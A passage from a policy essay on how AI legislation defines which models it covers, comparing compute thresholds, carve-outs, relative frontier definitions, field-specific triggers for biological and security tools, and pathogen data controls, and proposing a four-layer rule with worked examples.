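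Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, and against ordinary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. They also want officials to be able to change a measure's value or replace the measure. California's SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It combines compute with generality and revenue, but revenue is an ordinary measure of company size, and officials can only recommend changes to the definition.

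### Carve-outs, exemptions and a named updater

More detailed drafting advice comes from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, observe that arguments about scope often get stuck on the level of one threshold when another tool would solve the problem better. They suggest four:

- A carve-out excludes a whole category, such as small businesses.
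- Tiers give some developers only part of the duties.
- Multiple definitions let each duty apply to a different set of models.
- An exemption process releases a particular model, for example after months of use without contributing to the risk in question.

Using multiple definitions is probably the most useful of these proposals for specialised systems. A legislature could require safety frameworks only for large general models, and a short biological screening for protein models of any size. Carve-outs are riskier, since one for small businesses would exempt the 15-person firm. LawAI's staff see a similar danger in carve-outs for open-source models, and want any such carve-out to be open to revision if evidence shows that these models materially increase a specific risk.

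They consider the process for updating a definition to be perhaps its most important part. They say the law should name an official with enough expertise, set regular reviews, and include a purpose clause to prevent overreach. Under their sample clause, an updated definition could cover only models that are the most advanced in "at least one domain" or that substantially increase a stated harm.

A clause like this would be better than the one-way rule in the FRONTIER Act, under which officials could only raise thresholds. It would stop an agency from extending a law on catastrophic risk to ordinary chatbots, but would let the agency lower a threshold when smaller models became dangerous. The words "at least one domain" would also let officials include a leading model that only works on proteins. But the same words would let them include the world's best chess program, so drafters should also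 require evidence of danger.

### Defining the frontier by comparison

Some proposals avoid fixed numbers by comparing each model with the best ones available. One is the moving compute threshold that Kumar and Manning studied. A regulator could reset the threshold every three months, so that developers would know it before each period began. Kumar and Manning estimate that the threshold would cover six to eight new models a year if it included those trained with compute within a factor of about three of the largest training run, and 20 to 24 if the factor were about 32.

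Even the widest version would miss efficient models. If Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest run, the threshold would be

(5 × 10^26) / 32 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

or more than six times the compute of V4-Flash.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. That would probably cover V4-Flash, whose reasoning was about four months behind when it came out. It would also cover the leading open models, which in 2026 were mostly three to seven months behind.

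Under this definition, a developer can't be sure of its status until it has trained and tested the model. The number of covered models also depends on the pace of progress, because the cut-off is roughly the best score of a year ago. If progress slowed, the cut-off would approach today's best score and few models would exceed it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that the definition leaves out systems with a dangerous ability but poor general scores. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular "risk verticals", so that a system meeting any one of them would be covered.

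The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. Specialists there could respond to new evidence much faster than legislators. But they would consult the private sector on the definition, and large AI companies have far more staff to take part than universities do. Because the proposal concerns "frontier" models, Congress would also need to make clear whether a narrow model could qualify.

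A court might strike down an agency's definition of frontier AI. American judges do not let an agency decide matters of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it, and LawAI warns that defining frontier AI could be such a matter. An explicit instruction from Congress would answer most of this objection, but an agency that stretched an older law to cover AI would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

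### Lower thresholds for particular fields

A separate threshold for each dangerous field is the most direct way to cover narrow models. Heim and Koessler say such a threshold works only if more compute reliably brings more risk in that field and the number of developers above the threshold is manageable. They doubt that specialised biological tools meet either condition. These tools depend heavily on data quality. They also generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a useful threshold would cover a great many developers. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for large biological sequence models such as ESM3, though they find little research on how risk grows with compute there either.

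A hundredth of the EU's 10^25 is 10^23, the biological threshold in the rescinded American order, which left out most specialised tools.

Another approach is to control who can use a tool. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, proposed that access to biological AI tools should become stricter as their risk rises (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) calls the cost of managed access "prohibitive" for the academic groups that commonly build these tools, and concludes that it is probably not the right control for current tools.

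### Controlling data instead of models

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose regulating hazardous training data before it reaches any developer. They sort biological data into five levels, from level 0, which contains the vast majority and has no restrictions, to level 4, which contains data about what makes pandemic viruses more dangerous. Controls increase from access logs at level 1 to identity checks, approval of each use, and screening of applicants at the top. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that had been checked could leave.

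Requiring permission to train on certain biological data avoids most of the problems with defining models. Developers would need the same permission to train a small model as a large one on the same data, and nobody would have to decide whether either model was general. Computing power and software are widely available, but new biological data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, so there are fewer places to apply controls. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will continue to rely on large data sets.

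Experiments give the idea some support. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of certain viruses, and the model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect people. When other researchers retrained it on such data, its predictions improved. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports from tests of ESM3 that leaving data out doesn't fully remove an ability. Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that they will have to revise their levels if models can learn dangerous skills from ordinary sequences.

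The proposal covers only newly created data, since no law can recall what is already public. It would also do little about hacking tools, which can be trained on the huge amount of software code online. MegaSyn's developers made it dangerous by changing its goal, and restrictions on pathogen data would not have stopped them.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as researchers with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules because earlier policies made scientists guess whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They also want guaranteed deadlines and a right to appeal. American committees that control access to genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary.

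*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that delays could be very harmful in the first weeks of an epidemic. Under the proposal, officials would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but they would first have to recognise that one had begun.

Controls can also apply after a model has produced a design. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports the first serious bipartisan bill in Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

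### A rule with four layers

These ideas can be combined in one rule. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Layer | Which models | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| General filter | Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the regulator and tests for dangerous abilities. Heavier duties follow only if it finds one. |
| Exemption | A model above the filter that does one kind of task outside the listed dangerous fields | The developer files a short statement and is exempt after 30 days unless the regulator objects. |
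| Field trigger | A model built for biological sequences, toxic chemistry or finding software flaws, if it took more than 10^23 FLOP or trained on data listed as hazardous | The developer answers a short questionnaire. The regulator pays for a full test if the answers are worrying. |
| Designation | Any model, large or small, that evidence suggests gives real help with a listed harm | The regulator decides within 60 days, gives reasons, and must renew the decision every year. |

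Unlike the EU's designation power, the last layer doesn't require a model to be general. It is also stronger than a clause that California's legislators removed from SB 53. According to CSIS, that clause would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers created a substantial catastrophic risk, but only a new law could have moved those developers into the strictest class.

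Suppose a company trains a speech transcriber with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the general filter, but the company files its statement and has no further duties after 30 days. That is the right result with little burden on the company, provided the statement describes the system accurately. If the company built the transcriber from a language model that can still write computer code, the regulator would have to notice this.

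The large version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the field trigger. Its developer would answer the questionnaire but could not point to filtered training data, because Hayes and colleagues applied their filters only to ESM3-open. The regulator might therefore want a full test. ESM3-open is below the trigger by a factor of 37, and its filtered data would probably keep it out of the hazardous-data clause too. Excluding it seems reasonable given its weak results on viral proteins.

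But someone could download ESM3-open and retrain it on a billion tokens of hazardous data, which would take only

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The field trigger would cover this person because of the data, but an attacker would not fill in the questionnaire. Only controls on the data would help, and only if the data were not already public.

V4-Flash, an efficient open-weight model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of the general filter's threshold, and it isn't built for a listed field, so only designation could cover it. The regulator could download and test the model without the developer's help, but anyone else could also download it during the 60 days, and the regulator couldn't remove those copies whatever it decided. Designation would mainly help by requiring the developer to test the next version.

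Lowering the filter to 10^24 would cover V4-Flash in advance, but it would also wrongly include many more models. In the data Kumar and Manning used, four notable models had passed 10^25 by the end of 2023, and 19 had passed 10^24.

**A small security tool.** Suppose a start-up takes an open model with 3 billion parameters and trains it on 2 billion tokens of code so that it can find software flaws:

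6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP

The start-up's own training compute is far below the field trigger. But if the original model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting that compute would put the tool above the trigger, along with every other security product built on the same model, including those that only look for weak passwords. If drafters instead counted only the start-up's own training, they would make the opposite error, and the regulator would have to learn about the tool from its advertising, an employee or an incident.

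| System | Layer that applies | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | General filter, then exemption | The company might describe its model wrongly |
| ESM3, large version | Field trigger | Paperwork, and perhaps a test, even if the model is harmless |
| ESM3-open | None, unless designated | Others can retrain it in secret |
| V4-Flash | Designation only | Copies spread before the decision |
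| Small security tool | Designation only | The regulator may never hear of it |

The rule handles large narrow models well, whether or not they are dangerous, but is much weaker on small ones. Because it applies to each model separately, it could also miss a danger that appears only when a general agent uses a specialised tool.

### What the extra layers cost

Each layer adds words that people can dispute. The phrase "built for biological sequences" plainly covers ESM3, but it is less clear whether it covers a general scientific model that gets a tenth of its data from genetics. Under the states' current laws, a developer has to consider compute, generality and revenue. Under the four-layer rule, a developer might also need legal advice about the listed fields. Worked examples like the European Commission's would help, but only if they included borderline cases.

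Testing would be expensive too. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist capacity for evaluating frontier AI safety at only a few hundred full-time staff, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. If a proper test took one specialist two months, testing all 1,131 biological tools in RAND's survey would take

1,131 × 2 / 12 ≈ 189 years of work

That could occupy more than half of those specialists for a year, and many of them know little biology. If a questionnaire cleared 90% of the tools, the work would fall to about 19 person-years, though some dangerous tools would probably get through. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable regulators could also grant rapid exemptions, but governments would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

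Even modest duties would burden universities and small firms more than large companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups that can't manage an audit might not launch a product. Shared facilities and public funding for the full tests would help. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure computing platform because small laboratories could not afford their own. Imposing the field trigger without this money would probably drive some academic groups out of harmless research.

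Disputes over designation would be harder to avoid. A deadline protects developers from waiting indefinitely, but the law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If the case lapses, a developer can benefit by supplying information slowly, but if the model is covered automatically, the regulator has little reason to hurry. It is probably better to let the case lapse, but pause the deadline whenever the regulator is waiting for an answer from the developer. The regulator could often start testing open models without waiting for that answer.

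### The case for one simple number

Supporters of a single threshold can fairly object that a combined test would replace one rough rule with four disputed ones. A developer can usually tell in advance whether it will use 10^26 operations, and a small company far below that can ignore the law. LawAI's staff compare thresholds to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which is somewhat arbitrary but still useful. A simple law is also easier to pass and enforce, and it may protect people better than a sophisticated one that a small agency can't apply.

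But traffic law uses more than one test. It sets lower limits near schools, which resemble the field trigger, and makes dangerous driving an offence at any speed, which resembles the designation power. Higher speed also makes a crash worse in any car, but more compute doesn't make a chess program more dangerous.

The compute total also depends on which operations are counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could avoid oversight if the count left out discarded parts of training. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on versions it abandons and 7 × 10^25 on the one it keeps. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if every operation counts, which is just above the American threshold, but it falls well below the threshold if the abandoned versions are left out.

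This matters only near the threshold, and LawAI's staff are right that most developers will be far enough from it to know which side they are on. That certainty is valuable for general models but much less so for specialised ones, because a developer can be quite sure that its model is below 10^26 without anyone knowing whether it is dangerous.

Legislators could keep most of the simplicity by letting most developers ignore the extra layers. Under the four-layer rule, a company that builds an ordinary chatbot with less than 10^25 operations would need to check only that figure, unless the regulator contacted it. Developers in the listed fields would have more to do, and legislators should add a field only when they have evidence of danger and enough specialists to test the models in that field.
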